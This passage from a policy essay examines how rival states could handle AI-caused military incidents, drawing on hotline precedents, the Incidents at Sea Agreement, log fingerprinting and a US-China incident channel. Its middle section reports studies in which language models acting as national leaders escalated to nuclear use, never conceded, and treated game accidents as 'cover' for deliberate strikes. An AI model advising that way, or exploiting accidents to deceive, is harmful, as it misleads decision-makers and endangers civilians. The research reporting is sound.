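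A government that had planned the attack would also say that its AI did it. As with a no-first-use pledge, A has to back its claim with steps that a deliberate attacker would usually avoid, such as shutting down every copy of the agent and telling B how to restore the relays. If A would always take those steps after an accident but only one time in ten after a deliberate attack, they should change B's estimate. B would go from thinking there was an even chance of an accident to putting the chance at 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91 per cent.

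Automated replies use up the time A has to do any of this. If each program answers the other once a second, they can exchange 600 attacks in ten minutes, and each attack is one more to explain. Putting an officer in charge of the replies may not help much if the officer has only seconds to decide. In March 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot air defence system misclassified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The Patriot's crew had about a minute to decide, accepted the classification and shot the aircraft down, killing both airmen.

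An AI accident that shuts down a relay may be easier to forgive than an accident with a missile, since it need not kill anybody. The Forge's *autonomous and automated weapon systems and traditional dynamics conflict escalation* reports that in war games run by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, officers retaliated less aggressively for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft. But losing a relay, unlike losing a drone, could leave a government unsure whether it can still see incoming missiles.

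### What would an AI adviser recommend?

A commander who has ten minutes to decide may ask a language model what to do. To study the advice models give, researchers have had them play national leaders in crises. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early example in which none of five models de-escalated over 14 simulated days.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of imaginary nuclear powers, against each other and against copies of themselves. Every turn, both sides announced an intention and then privately chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight actions that involved some concession, even when it was losing.

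Payne also built accidents into the game. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the game would replace it with one up to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew about it, and it could have explained the mistake in a public statement. But in several of the passages Payne quotes, the models looked for ways to exploit the accident. Claude reasoned that its accident might "provide cover" for a deliberate nuclear move, because the rival might see both as parts of one strategy. All-out nuclear war occurred three times in the tournament, twice because an accident pushed GPT-5.2 beyond the already extreme action it had chosen.

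GPT-5.2 seemed much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons when it faced a deadline. It used them in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight of its games with one. Several of the games with deadlines also threatened the player's survival, so time pressure may not fully explain the difference. Still, a model that looks cautious in a test without a deadline may not be cautious when a commander has ten minutes to decide.

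The rules of the game probably account for some of this aggression. A side gained territory by choosing a more extreme action than its rival, and it won once it had gained enough. In one scenario, the players were told that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. Under such rules, a model may escalate only because that is how to win the game.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by asking models for single recommendations, with nothing to win. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation, and the researchers varied which real country was making the decision. Eight American and Chinese models answered each of 9,514 prompts five times. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for the most restrained model to 23 per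 cent for the least. Nearly all of these recommended threats, and no model recommended use in more than 2 per cent of its answers.

For anyone seeking advice from the models, their inconsistency is a more serious problem than their average answer. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, even though nothing but the order of the options changed. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear recommendations from three of the models. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), a study mentioned by Jensen and colleagues, found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

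These results are a good reason not to rely on one model's answer to one question in a crisis. They are much weaker evidence of how states would behave. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), a related experiment, explicitly does not claim that models mirror human leaders or states. Like the people who answered surveys about nuclear use, a model doesn't face the consequences of its choices. The models in these experiments are also older than today's best, which may behave differently.

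### The American and Chinese incident channel

When the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York in September 2026, American officials proposed a channel for the two countries to notify each other about AI incidents. Days later, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The two announcements, printed in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical except that the American one uses "SI" instead of "AI".

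Lonergan classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals understand each other without limiting what either may build. On 10 November Bessent said the two sides would also share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the public still did not know how serious an incident had to be before one side alerted the other, who would staff the channel, or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

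Whether the channel works could depend on who staffs it. In the invented case, a naval engineer is the first to suspect the truth, and the engineer's warning has to reach somebody with permission to tell the other side. In China, the foreign ministry's arms control department handles both AI and nuclear weapons. In Washington, according to AsiaOne, the National Security Council, the State Department and the Pentagon share that work.

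Tianjiao Jiang, who proposed barring AI from attacking nuclear command systems, wants a separate military hotline for AI incidents. A government could use it to report that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. That last message may be the most useful, because a government can honestly send it within minutes, before it knows what went wrong. Jiang also proposes protecting energy, finance and healthcare systems, where an AI accident could harm civilians and put leaders under pressure to respond.

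### Will anyone answer?

The best-known precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after slow messages had added to the danger of the Cuban missile crisis. It carried text instead of speech, which reduced the risk of mistranslation and gave leaders time to think. On 8 June 1967, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, apparently by mistake. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the American aircraft flying towards the ship were only going to investigate. Soviet warships were nearby, and without the message their commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war.

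China has been much less willing to talk during a crisis. In April 2001, an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan, and the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach senior Chinese officials. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. China has also suspended military talks in protest, as it did in August 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan.

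The China scholar Carla Freeman gives a reason that has little to do with equipment. AsiaOne quotes her as saying that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer". A channel that depends on such a decision would be useless in the first ten minutes after an accident. But A mainly needs B to read its message, and B can reply later. The two governments could authorise duty officers to receive alerts, confirm receipt and pass them on, but not to negotiate.

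#### Rules for captains

A second Cold War precedent was an agreement to curb dangerous behaviour before it led to a crisis. American and Soviet warships used to harass each other at sea, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations and use agreed signals to show their intentions. It also barred them from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. The two navies reported incidents through their attachés and met every year to review them.

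The agreement worked well because it required little of either navy. It did not limit the size or weapons of either navy, and the officers who ran it wanted to avoid collisions and worked without much publicity. Some incidents still occurred. In 1988, Soviet ships in the Black Sea deliberately bumped two American warships that had entered waters the Soviet Union claimed. But the annual meetings gave both navies a routine way to complain.

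An equivalent for military AI could list networks that automated systems must leave alone and require regular meetings between the officers who run those systems. The signals would be harder to copy, because a warship hoisting a flag is already visible, while a program inside a rival's network usually depends on staying hidden. A navy can also discipline a reckless captain, but it has to find and correct a software fault in every copy of the program.

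### Settling responsibility, delay and evidence in advance

A government could announce beforehand that it takes responsibility for everything its military AI systems do. This is close to existing international law, under which a state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces even when they exceed their orders. The law is less helpful when a private company owns the system, because a company's acts usually count as the state's only if the state directed or controlled them. The announcement could also cover systems owned by companies that work for the armed forces.

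A promise of compensation would also make the excuse less useful to a cheat. With the payoffs used earlier, a side gains 2 by breaking a limit once. If it had to pay 2 whenever the victim accepted its excuse, it would gain nothing, however often the victim forgave it. But a disabled warning system would be hard to price, and a government that expected its breach to win a war would willingly pay.

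A delay before retaliating would give states time to explain an accident. A state could let its software block an attack and repair the damage automatically, but allow action against the other side's network only after a fixed wait and on a person's order. Financial markets have used similar pauses. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes as trading programs reacted to each other. A futures exchange in Chicago automatically paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. But an exchange can impose a pause on everyone, while a state that waits has to trust its rival to wait too. Waiting is also much safer for a government whose forces would survive a real attack. In the invented case, an hour's delay would have been enough if B did not fear losing its missiles within that hour.

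Logs could help afterwards, when B wants proof. But a government could alter computer records as easily as the German navy replaced the page in *U-30*'s log. To guard against this, each side could regularly send the other a cryptographic fingerprint of its logs, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but would no longer match if anyone changed them. After an accident, A would hand over the relevant entries, and B could check that A had not rewritten them.

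This method can't show that the original entries were true or complete, so a government planning an attack could write a misleading log in advance. The entries might also reveal how A's defences work. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off between transparency and security in arms inspections. A might accept that risk to avoid a war, but probably not for a minor incident. Checking the logs would take hours or days, so they can support an apology but can't replace the first message.

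### Why a rival might refuse

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling advised governments to settle before a war who would send and receive messages, on whose authority, with what equipment and through which intermediaries, and who would take over if those people were dead. He warned that twelve hours of confusion over how to make contact could lose the chance to keep a war limited, and in the invented case ten minutes would be enough.

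He also saw why a rival might refuse such arrangements. If both sides know they can keep a war small, starting one looks less dangerous. A government that relies on the fear of a large war to deter its enemy may therefore prefer to leave the limits uncertain. Chinese officials have reportedly made a similar complaint about American proposals for crisis communication, comparing them to giving a speeding driver a seat belt. In their view, the United States should stop sending ships and aircraft close to China instead of making the encounters safer.

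This objection is weaker for accidents than for limited wars, because nobody chooses to have an accident. But governments choose how much authority to give their software, and they might give it more if its mistakes were reliably excused. Compensation would partly counter that by keeping accidents expensive.

A government can make some preparations even if its rival refuses to agree to anything. It can name the office that would send its alerts, keep records that it could later disclose, and stop its own software from retaliating without a person's order. It can also publish the form its first message would take, so that officers on the other side would recognise it even if their leaders had never agreed to a channel.
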